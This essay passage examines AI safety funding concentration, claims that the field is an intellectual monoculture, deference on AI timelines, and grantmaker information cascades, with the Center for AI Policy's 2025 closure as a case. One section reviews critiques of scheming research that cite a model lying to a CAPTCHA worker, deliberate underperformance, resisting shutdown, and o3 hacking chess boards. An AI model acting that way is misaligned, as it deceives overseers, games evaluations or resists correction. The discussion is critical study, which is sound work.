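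This doesn't establish that concentration rose steadily, because estimates for the year in between differ widely. For 2024, McAleese attributed $63.6m of a $111.2m total to Open Philanthropy, or 57%. Coefficient has since put its own AI safety commitments for that year at $168m, and substituting this figure into McAleese's estimate raises its share to 78%. But Coefficient's 2025 appeal for more funders put climate philanthropy at $9bn to $15bn in 2023, and estimated that this was about 20 times as much as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies an AI safety total of $450m to $750m, of which $168m would be only 22% to 37%. These totals must cover different kinds of work, and the choice of total affects Coefficient's share more than any change from one year to the next.

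### Funds, donors and decision-makers

A few funders provide most of the money for AI safety, so a count of funders makes the field look more dispersed than it is. *Trace*, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026, covered over 700 funders when *Announcing Trace* introduced it and more than 800 by November. Where funders don't report, Manifund fills the gaps with its own guesses.

The largest donor's share is harder to work out than the largest fund's. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that most of the $7bn Coefficient has given away so far came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But other donors' contribution is growing. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), they provided over $200m of the more than $1bn that Coefficient directed in 2025 across all its causes.

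If other donors also supply a fifth of Coefficient's AI safety money in 2026, about $800m of it comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Adding the $29m Moskovitz is giving through SFF's main round and about $5m through the first round of Lightcone Commons would bring the couple's share to 45% of the table's total. If they supply all of Coefficient's AI money, their share is 56%. Counting donors instead of funds therefore changes the measured concentration less than one might expect. Astralis's single row, by contrast, combines well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates.

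The number of people making funding decisions differs from the number of funders. Coefficient has 43 people on AI-focused grantmaking teams, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Its $1bn therefore reflects more than one person's judgment, although the grantmakers all work for the same organisation. But some people have a say in more than one fund. JueYan Zhang runs AISTOF and advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme. Ajeya Cotra, who left Coefficient in 2025, also advises that programme. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, one of Coefficient's main grantees, and sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a government fund.

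### Could a grantee replace its main funder?

A large funder has less power over an organisation that could find the same money elsewhere. Epoch AI is a useful test because it publishes the donations of $70,000 or more that it receives. Since 2022, about $47.8m of the listed money (about 96%) has come from Coefficient and about $2.2m from everyone else, excluding one gift from Schmidt Sciences with no amount given. If the October 2026 payment covers one year, that $2.2m would replace about five weeks of it. Epoch AI also earns money from contracts with AI companies, governments and others, which may make it less dependent on Coefficient, but it doesn't publish the amounts.

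A list of several funders can hide the same dependence. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, and presents their variety as a source of resilience, but doesn't give the amount from each. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* (2026), which copies Coefficient's grants list, shows a single grant of $28.7 million in September 2025. If the copy is right, that grant is nearly all of the announced total. One of the other four supporters, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has also received money from Coefficient.

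Large organisations have few potential funders. The $160m grant to Resolution is more than any fund except Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expects to give in all of 2026. In its main round, SFF recommended 115 grants totalling $63m, an average of about $550,000 each. Replacing Redwood's new grant, which is worth more than $35m a year, would take over half of that round. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that safety organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. He was talking about philanthropy in general, but very few philanthropists could replace a grant of this size.

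Most of the money from other funders is also hard to apply for. Manifund expects funders other than Coefficient to give $852m in 2026, but only about $142m of that comes from the six that take general applications. The rest comes from funds that mostly look for grantees themselves or open applications only for particular topics. An organisation that loses its Coefficient grant therefore can't count on Macroscopic or Astralis to consider the same proposal.

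Someone who needs $20,000 for a few months of research has more options, since SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund all consider small requests. But not all of them are independent of Coefficient, which handed its career-transition grants to BlueDot in September 2026, along with money to support them.

### Why Coefficient wants more funders

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving called its share of AI safety funding "concentrated" and gave several reasons for wanting other donors, besides funding the grants that Good Ventures declines. It said that conservative policy groups are more credible when they have conservative funders, as are groups working on European policy when they have European funders. When grantees limit how much they take from any one source, an extra dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give another dollar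 too. Coefficient also thinks the field has too little money overall. It estimated that the grants it could recommend to outside donors were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

Coefficient hopes that other donors will correct its blind spots, and its own record offers some evidence that they can. It was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and it was glad that AISTOF had already funded some of that work. Coefficient then raised its own technical safety grants from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025. AISTOF had far less money, but it didn't need Coefficient's agreement to act on a different judgment.

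New donors may not provide that kind of check. Coefficient welcomes independent advisers such as Longview, but its own staff advise more than 20 donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. When donors follow Coefficient's advice, grantees rely less on Good Ventures' money but still depend just as much on Coefficient's judgment.

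## Is AI safety an intellectual monoculture?

A field is an intellectual monoculture if most people in it share the same assumptions, training and sources, so that one flaw affects them all. Even a field with dozens of equal funders could be one. New donors would do little to correct AI safety's mistakes if their advisers had learned everything from the same sources as Coefficient's staff. Several critics say AI safety is a monoculture. They have reasonable evidence that many people in the field share a background and take some of their views from a few colleagues. They have much less evidence about how closely those people's beliefs agree, and very little evidence that the shared beliefs are false.

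### The critics' case

The most detailed academic version of the charge is about a wider field, the study of existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that a single outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", has dominated this field since the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped found it in the early 2000s. This outlook combines transhumanism, which sees value in exploring posthuman forms of life; total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being; and strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the distant future should sometimes decide what we do now. When they wrote the paper, Cremer and Kemp worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that did much of the field's research.

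Cremer and Kemp's evidence of dominance is mostly indirect. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. But Bostrom's papers came out in 2002 and 2013, and the other came out in 2018. Bostrom's papers averaged about 39 citations a year each and the alternative about eight, so adjusting for age reduces the ratio from about forty-four to one to about five to one. People also cite work they reject, as Cremer and Kemp do here. They add that most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, that technology billionaires supplied much of its money, and that moral philosophers of one school dominated its senior ranks.

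Much of Cremer and Kemp's argument is about values, but part of it bears directly on AI strategy. They think leading authors treat technological progress as practically unstoppable, and therefore recommend research on making advanced AI safe instead of efforts to delay or prevent it. If that assumption is wrong, everyone who started from it overlooked the same option. Cremer and Kemp cite a 1976 treaty against military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it, as evidence that governments can hold a technology back. People in AI safety now argue openly about whether to seek a pause, so the field is less uniform on this question than Cremer and Kemp found it.

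They want the field to recruit people with different values and beliefs. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page to argue that diversity improves accuracy more than better individual judgment does. This claim is too strong as a general rule, because people who think differently may also be much less accurate.

In January 2023, about ten members of the effective altruism movement, most of whom worked on existential risk, made a broader complaint in *Doing EA Better*. They published it anonymously because they feared for their careers and funding. They describe the typical member as a young white man from a comfortable Western family who studied philosophy, mathematics, computing or economics at an elite university and reads a narrow range of blogs. They say the movement's reading lists rely on a few authors and ignore whole disciplines that study disasters and technology. *Existential security*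 (2023), an academic article, also notes that existential risk studies has engaged relatively little with sociology and social theory, despite its professed commitment to interdisciplinary work.

The anonymous authors think the movement welcomes technical corrections, such as a proposal to rate some programme 12% higher, but resists criticism of its basic beliefs or prominent members. They think its online forum makes this worse, because some users' votes counted up to sixteen times as much as others' and the site hid comments with low scores. They rely on research on collective intelligence and on their own experience, which outsiders can't easily check. They were also describing influential parts of effective altruism, not AI safety as such.

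In a 2024 study, Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, examined how AI safety forms and spreads its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge, and that its members take its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. A student could discover the field through a campus group, get career advice from the same network and later publish on its forums, meeting the same assumptions at every stage. The researchers didn't examine other communities in similar depth, so we can't tell from the study whether AI safety is unusually closed. Economists, for example, also have their own career ladders, working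 papers and prizes.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* attributes part of the insularity to the field's need to share results quickly. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, compares three months in frontier AI to three years elsewhere. Researchers therefore post their results on preprint servers or LessWrong, where colleagues respond quickly but few outsiders check the work. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

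Transformer's main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in this research misguided and attributes the surge to the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Academic language researchers complain that newcomers to the subject keep rediscovering existing methods. But Transformer reports that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of this work, which suggests that fashions in the field can fade. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the article itself is some evidence against the harshest version of the monoculture charge.

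### Whose timelines people adopt

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspects that people talk about AI timelines far more often than they work them out for themselves. If so, they may be treating one another's estimates as independent when nearly all of them come from the same small group of people (Clarke uses ten as an example).

Clarke asked readers of LessWrong and the effective altruism forum to name the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines, and allowed them to name themselves. In October 2022, 91 people replied. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, report that the most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common were the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano,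 Eliezer Yudkowsky (founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) and Holden Karnofsky (co-founder of Open Philanthropy). Each of these came up about twice as often as anyone further down. Weighting first choices more heavily changed the order slightly but not the general picture.

Because some of these people rely on similar assumptions or arguments, Clarke and McCaffary also counted them in clusters. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's forecasting model in one cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo in a third by himself. They named the first cluster after Open Philanthropy, though they said the name wasn't meant to make a point. Still, three of the five people that respondents named most often were in that cluster, and two of those three worked for the field's largest funder.

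A small example shows how much deference of this kind could matter. Suppose 90 people estimate when very capable AI will arrive. Thirty work it out for themselves, thirty adopt one specialist's estimate, and the other thirty divide equally among five other specialists. There are then 36 separate estimates. If these are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the variance of the plain average of all 90 answers is

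s²[30 × (1/90)² + (30/90)² + 5 × (6/90)²] ≈ 0.137s²

This makes the 90 answers worth about 7.3 independent judgments. If everyone said whom they were following, as Clarke recommends, an observer could count each of the 36 estimates once and get the equivalent of 36 independent judgments from the same people.

We can't tell from the survey how closely the real field resembles this example. The answers are four years old, and the respondents chose to take part and decided for themselves what counted as deferring. Someone who read Cotra's report for an hour and accepted its assumptions could have answered "my own view". One commenter thought people would be reluctant to admit, even to themselves, that they had no view of their own. Another suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to the popular ones. If either is right, the survey understates how much people rely on the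 same few sources.

Another reader, commenting on Clarke's original warning, recalled tracing one such chain in 2018. More than a dozen people had said, on the word of people they trusted, that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When the reader questioned a couple of them further, the claim led back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. So the dozen opinions may have added almost nothing to Hassabis's own, although the prediction came true about a year later.

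People can also share errors by dismissing the same sceptics, since they will all miss whatever those sceptics get right. One commenter described a habit of "anti-deference", in which people in the field dismiss an argument because a well-known sceptic, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, has made it.

### Who works with whom

How uniform AI safety looks depends partly on who counts as being in it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that view, the field includes studies of racial bias in hiring software and contains several traditions that disagree about a great deal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were narrower. If it includes only people who worry about losing control of very capable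 AI, its members agree about that worry by definition.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. It used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 relevant papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords counted as ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. It classified authors by adding up their papers' scores. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The figure would have been about 51% if the specialists had chosen collaborators without regard to field.

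But the 83.1% seems to leave out more than half of the people in the network, since 2,328 of the 4,564 had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also give figures of 73.5% for safety specialists and 68.2% for ethics specialists, and it is odd for the overall figure to be higher than both. The three figures are consistent if the calculation excludes every collaboration with a mixed-record author. For every 100 collaborations within safety, there would then be about 77 within ethics and 36 between the two, so 177 out of 213, or 83.1%, would be within a single field. If so, the figure describes how often specialists stay within their field when they work with other specialists, and it doesn't mean that four-fifths of safety researchers' collaborations are with one another.

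AI ethics is also insular, and its researchers are less connected to each other than safety researchers are. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of at most five collaborations links 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, and 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field. They also emphasise that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics specialists. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from a few authors having a great many co-authors and would exist without any division between the fields.

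These data are weak evidence about the community that the critics have in mind. The safety keywords include robustness, explainability and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Many engineers who work on these topics have no particular view about existential risk. The data also exclude preprints and forum posts, where much of the community's work appears.

Co-authorship also doesn't measure shared belief, since co-authors can disagree about every key question. People who have never met can pick up the same mistaken assumption from the same book. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still travel between the fields in other ways.

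### Reading scheming into the evidence

Shared expectations can affect what researchers see in their own results. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Lessons from a Chimp* about research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with human aims. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, so their criticism comes from within the field, if the field is defined broadly.

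Those attempts seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected moments like this without asking how often an apt combination would turn up by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, shared their excitement and hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim would interpret for wild apes. But he also documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it, and that Nim's most famous long "sentence" was a string of sixteen signs begging for an orange.

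Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in scheming research up to mid-2025. Many claims relied on anecdotes, and studies often lacked a proper control condition. Researchers hadn't clearly defined scheming, and they described their results in language the evidence didn't justify. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for the model. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. It did, but so would a model that was simply following instructions.

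They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model resists being shut down. In these experiments, the model often receives two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be switched off. Researchers could give it equally conflicting instructions about something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over shutdown is not evidence that it wants to survive.

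Summerfield and colleagues partly blame the community. They say that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers, and that these authors belong to a tight-knit group that considers human-level AI a near-term possibility, which creates a constant risk of "groupthink". This is plausible, but they infer it from who wrote the papers and don't test whether people outside the group would interpret the same transcripts differently. A missing control isn't proof of groupthink either, since a researcher working alone can also forget one. Summerfield and colleagues accept some of the literature's findings, including that OpenAI's o3 model was hacking when it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a stronger program. They also praise the field for sharing data and code, and consider scheming possible in principle.

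### The defence

Some researchers say the charge of monoculture doesn't describe them. In an online debate about it, one who had worked at OpenAI recalled starting on safety before reading Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence*, and while disliking MIRI's approach. This researcher's feel for numerical algorithms led to different intuitions about systems that are only approximately right, but the researcher still concluded that many of the classic arguments needed only modest repairs. This is good evidence against the charge, because someone with different training examined the arguments and largely accepted them. But it is only one case, and the researcher had been learning from others in the field almost from the start.

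Another participant in the debate said that many active safety researchers, perhaps most, know Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views but accept only parts of them. The person who made the charge thought that what people first read about a subject could shape their thinking even if they later rejected it. If everyone first hears about AI risk through a story in which an AI suddenly becomes far more capable, they may spend years arguing about how sudden the jump will be and give little thought to dangers that don't involve one.

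People in the field disagree deeply about strategy. Yudkowsky expects any superintelligence built with current methods to be uncontrollable and cause human extinction, while others devote their careers to making those methods safer. Hendrycks thinks one of the field's most popular research programmes is a mistake. These people can't all be making the same error about how hard alignment is, because they give very different answers. But they may still share an assumption that their disagreement depends on, such as that very capable AI will behave like an agent with goals of its own. The monoculture charge therefore looks weak on the difficulty of alignment or the case for a pause, and stronger on the beliefs that lead people to join the field.

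The AI profession as a whole is not a monoculture. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers in machine learning, and found two clusters of opinion: AI as a controllable tool and AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The survey defined "AGI" as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. This table gives the average agreement with five of the survey's statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

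| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

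The answers give the defence some support. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation. Yet only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is AI safety's term for the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Some experts therefore seem to have reached one of AI safety's central beliefs without knowing the literature behind it. But only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

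The survey provides little evidence about disagreement among safety researchers themselves. It reached about ten, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and their averages suggest that only seven answered. At least five of those seven strongly disagreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Seven people with much the same training can't represent the field, though their agreement on this question is striking.

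Field also found that people who knew AI safety concepts were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, and suggests that some sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments. A critic could reply that people absorb the conclusions along with the vocabulary, or that only worried people bother to learn it. In any case, the link was weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers about overstated risk. Field also gave each participant one of four short readings at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. None clearly changed people's minds. This suggests that a few minutes with AI safety arguments doesn't convert experts, but the experiment didn't test the effect of spending several years among people who accept them.

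Defenders have also asked critics for examples. One reader of *Doing EA Better* asked its authors to name one high-quality critique of the movement's foundations that the movement hadn't considered properly. Another thought that some radical critics had failed to persuade anyone because their arguments were bad, and doubted that any movement would enthusiastically fund people who call it morally corrupt. Asking for examples is fair, because a field should ignore bad arguments, and the number of unsuccessful critics means little until someone assesses what they said.

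The anonymous authors did have one good example. An entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The entry won nothing, and FTX collapsed soon afterwards. But the warning was about a donor, so it doesn't show that anyone ignored a good argument about AI.

The authors also say that senior figures tried to stop the publication of *Democratising Risk*, largely because they feared offending funders. If true, this is serious, though the attempt failed. In 2024 Cremer and Kemp republished the work as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. The anonymous authors' own essay got a friendlier reception. A week later, they reported in *Preamble to the Preamble* that very prominent members had written to them and were willing to discuss concrete changes.

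### Telling a sound consensus from a shared mistake

From the outside, a correct consensus looks a lot like groupthink. In both cases, people have read the same books, cite one another and lose patience with objections they have heard many times. Suppose a close-knit group would agree 90% of the time if its view were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Learning that the group agrees should then multiply an observer's odds that the view is true by only 0.9/0.8, so someone who began at 50% should move to about 53%.

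The critics' agreement with one another has the same weakness. *Doing EA Better* borrows the idea of a techno-utopian approach from Cremer and Kemp, and Transformer reprints the warning about groupthink from Summerfield and colleagues. The four sources therefore provide fewer than four independent assessments.

Better evidence would come from tests in which a sound consensus and a shared mistake should lead to different results. Physicists have many such tests, because a false theory eventually makes a prediction that fails. *Doing EA Better* argues that uniformity is especially dangerous in the study of existential risk because the field has so few of them. Research on current AI models has more. In the shutdown experiments, researchers could run the dessert version alongside the original and ask sceptical outsiders who don't know the hypothesis to classify the transcripts. If models resist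 shutdown much more often than they waver over desserts, and the outsiders' classifications match the researchers', groupthink becomes a poor explanation.

For questions that experiments can't settle yet, the field could pay capable people from other disciplines to study its arguments for several weeks. They would record their views before and after, without learning what safety researchers or the other participants believed. If most of them came to agree with the field, that would be strong evidence that its arguments persuade people on their merits. If they understood the arguments well but remained divided, the agreement inside the field would be due more to deference, or to who chooses to join. Some forecasting tournaments have already brought safety specialists and outsiders together in a similar way.

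Researchers could also check the direction of past errors. When people judge independently, some of their predictions for specific dates should turn out too high and others too low. If nearly all the predictions miss on the same side, a common source is more likely, although a surprising event can also make independent forecasters err in the same direction. To test the claim that the field ignores good criticism, researchers could collect old critiques, including ones that nobody took up, and ask reviewers who don't know how the field responded to judge which turned out to be right. If the neglected critiques were right as often as the influential ones, the field was not selecting critiques for quality.

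Terrace, who exposed the shared mistake in ape language research, was one of the field's enthusiasts. To find it, he needed complete records and a willingness to publish what they showed, not a different background. Funders then withdrew from the whole line of research. An AI safety researcher who found a similar flaw in a popular programme would know that many colleagues could lose their grants if it were published.

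## How can one funder's mistake become a whole field's mistake?

A funder that gets an important question wrong can spread the mistake without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a hundred researchers are evenly divided over whether AI companies will keep cooperating with safety work, and the main funder thinks they will. Each year it renews the grants of 90% of the researchers who agree and 70% of those who don't, and anyone who loses a grant leaves the field. After five years, about 30 of the fifty who agreed remain, but only about eight of the fifty who disagreed, so 78% of the field agrees with the funder. A newcomer would see a broad consensus among experienced researchers.

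We don't know how strong this filter is in AI safety, because surveys of the field miss the people who have left it. In 2024, a senior grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with major premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed such risks at all. This is some evidence against a strong filter, and it shows that the funder did not require agreement with those premises. But a weaker filter could still remove most critics, as in the example above, where they nearly disappear even though most of their grants are renewed. To measure the filter, we would need to compare how often the funder turns down critics and supporters with equally good proposals.

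The same exchange included a disagreement about conservative groups working on AI policy. The grantmaker said that promising proposals were scarce and that millions of dollars were available for good ones. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy didn't meet most of the people who could do this work, partly because of its own earlier choices. Both could be right, since a funder can look hard for good applicants and find few because nobody paid to train them several years earlier.

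Training programmes could have this effect on a larger scale. Coefficient pays for many of the courses and fellowships through which people enter AI safety. A former employee of an advocacy group counted more than ten fellowships that prepare people for AI safety research, and none that leads directly into advocacy. A grantmaker who compares applications from researchers and advocates may then sincerely find the researchers more impressive. An early preference could plausibly reinforce itself in this way, but we can't tell from the number of fellowships whether they change what people believe. The former employee also reported that Open Philanthropy seemed open to funding an organisation that would train advocates.

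### Writing for the funder

Applicants also adapt their plans to what they think a funder wants. The best evidence comes from the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, whose *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* reports that when its staff suggest an activity, grantees occasionally respond with a major proposal to do it, even when they have good reasons to think it's a bad idea and know more about the subject than the funder. Applicants may also treat casual interest as encouragement and put a lot of work into a plan that the funder never seriously considered.

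A funder can become too confident in its view when applicants repeat that view back to it. Suppose a funder mentions to ten organisations that the field needs more work on some method, and six of them propose it. The funder may take the six proposals as evidence that people close to the work see the same need. If the organisations were only responding to the remark, the funder has learned only that they want funding.

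Grantees could correct the mistake by objecting, but Open Philanthropy says it doesn't get much pushback by default and worries that people notice its mistakes without mentioning them. It tells staff to ask for criticism directly, to change something in response when they can, and to talk to people who are too powerful to care what a funder thinks. It also surveys grantees and lets them answer anonymously.

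These admissions cover all of Open Philanthropy's causes, and we can't tell from them how often AI safety organisations give up a better plan. They are still fairly strong evidence that the problem exists, since a funder has little reason to invent it. An adviser to large donors describes something similar, having sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan.

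### When grantmakers copy one another

If one funder rejects an approach, others could still fund it, unless they take the first refusal as a reason to refuse as well. The result is what economists call an information cascade, in which people deciding one after another copy earlier choices and stop adding their own information. This can happen even if everyone is sensible and nobody cares about fitting in.

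Suppose grantmakers decide one after another whether an approach is worth funding. At the start, yes and no are equally likely to be the right answer. Each grantmaker investigates privately and reaches a tentative conclusion, or signal, which is right 70% of the time. The signals are independent in the same sense as votes in Condorcet's theorem. Each grantmaker sees what the earlier ones decided but not what they found. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a grantmaker follows their own signal.

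The first grantmaker has only one signal and follows it. If the second grantmaker's signal agrees, they make the same decision. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out, and the second grantmaker follows their own. The first two decisions therefore reveal both signals. If both are refusals, the third grantmaker should refuse too, because even a favourable signal would be outnumbered two to one. The fourth sees three refusals but knows that the third grantmaker would have refused whatever their signal was, so the third refusal adds no information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later grantmaker.

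Both of the first two signals are right with probability 0.7², or 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3², or 0.09. The remaining probability, 0.42, is the chance that they disagree, in which case the third grantmaker starts afresh. If x is the chance that the sequence eventually locks onto the wrong answer, then

x = 0.09 + 0.42x

x = 0.09/0.58 ≈ 0.16

So the whole field ends up wrong about 16% of the time, however many grantmakers it has. There is a 58% chance that the first two decisions settle the outcome, and an 82% chance that the first four do.

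If 101 grantmakers shared their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong about once in 77,000 times. Five grantmakers who did this would be right 84% of the time, about as often as a cascade of any length. Grantmakers in a cascade have the same kind of information, but nearly all of it goes unshared.

The result depends on what grantmakers do when the evidence is balanced. If they toss a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade rises to 25%. If they defer to the previous decision, everyone copies the first grantmaker, and the field is wrong 30% of the time. The last case seems closest to a field in which small funders give a large one the benefit of the doubt.

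A cascade can also be fragile. In the main version of the model, the two signals that start it together justify only about 84% confidence. A later grantmaker whose own signal is right 90% of the time should therefore follow it, even against the earlier decisions. Anyone who publishes their reasons also helps others count the evidence correctly. The danger is greatest when later funders are no better informed than earlier ones and nobody explains a refusal.

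Real funders also differ in other ways from those in the model. A grant from a large funder may discourage others from giving because the project no longer needs their money. Open Philanthropy has said that the other donors it advises decline most of its recommendations, though they may still accept its judgment about what isn't worth recommending.

Some donors avoid what a large funder supports instead of copying it. One donor wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* of avoiding anything Open Philanthropy had funded, as a rule of thumb, because of an 80% credence that its judgment on AI policy was bad. One reader objected that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". A donor who follows such a rule strictly will fund some projects that the large funder wrongly rejected. But the large funder's decisions still determine the donor's choices, and the rule excludes projects that the funder was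 right to support.

### The Center for AI Policy

A 2025 dispute gives a rare view of how AI safety funders reject an organisation. The Center for AI Policy, which started in 2023 with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, lobbied the US Congress for binding safety laws. Its main proposal would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block any system whose audit it found inadequate. In less than two years, according to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, the Center held 406 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three to strengthen draft bills. None of the bills passed.

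In 2024 several donors wrote the Center six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and the Center hired on the assumption that such donations would continue. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe lists eight organisations and individuals that declined to help, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund. They gave no specific criticisms of the Center's work. Some said other opportunities looked more promising, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that the Center wasn't a good use of money. The Center needed about $1.6m a year for a staff of ten and had $150,000 left. By June it had stopped operating.

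Eight refusals are much stronger evidence against an organisation if the funders reached their decisions independently. If eight funders had each investigated it independently and each was right 70% of the time, their refusals would multiply the odds that it was a poor investment by (0.7/0.3)⁸, or nearly 900. If seven of them had simply trusted the eighth, the refusals would multiply the odds by only about 2.3. The remarks about third parties suggest that the real figure was somewhere in between. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the Center before, also admitted that they were not a Washington insider and were "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

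At least one potential donor openly reasoned this way. In a discussion of the Center's appeal, this person admitted they couldn't judge an advocacy group from outside. They argued that major funders usually knew more and had reasons not to publish their criticisms, so supporting a group that every major funder had passed over would be risky. This is sensible advice for one donor, but if every small donor follows it, the Center can't survive a mistake by the large ones.

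Copying may also explain the Center's success in 2024. Donors who give six-figure sums after half an hour are probably relying on a reputation, and the Center's may have been better than it deserved. The later refusals might have been a correction, and we can't tell from the sequence of decisions whether donors were wrong the first time or the second.

### The charge against the funders

*An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe's seven-part essay series, generalizes from the Center's difficulties to the whole field. It estimates that AI governance work in the United States employs three researchers for every advocate, and argues that the ratio should be reversed because researchers have already proposed many good policies, but nobody has drafted them as bills or lobbied for them. The series blames the imbalance on two features of the large funders: most of their grantmakers come from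 research, and they judge applications too informally.

The series' evidence about staff is a count, based on public profiles, of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The count includes one clear expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with slight political experience. Counting a borderline case as half an expert and slight experience as 15% of one gives five experts, compared with the equivalent of 19 researchers.

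The 3.8 to 1 ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on the five borderline cases. It would be 2.2 to 1 if all five counted fully as advocates and 8.6 to 1 if all five counted as researchers. Either way, researchers outnumber advocates, which makes it plausible that research proposals got a more sympathetic reading. But the match between the grantmakers' backgrounds and their grants doesn't show that one caused the other, because funders who already believed in research would have hired researchers to assess it.

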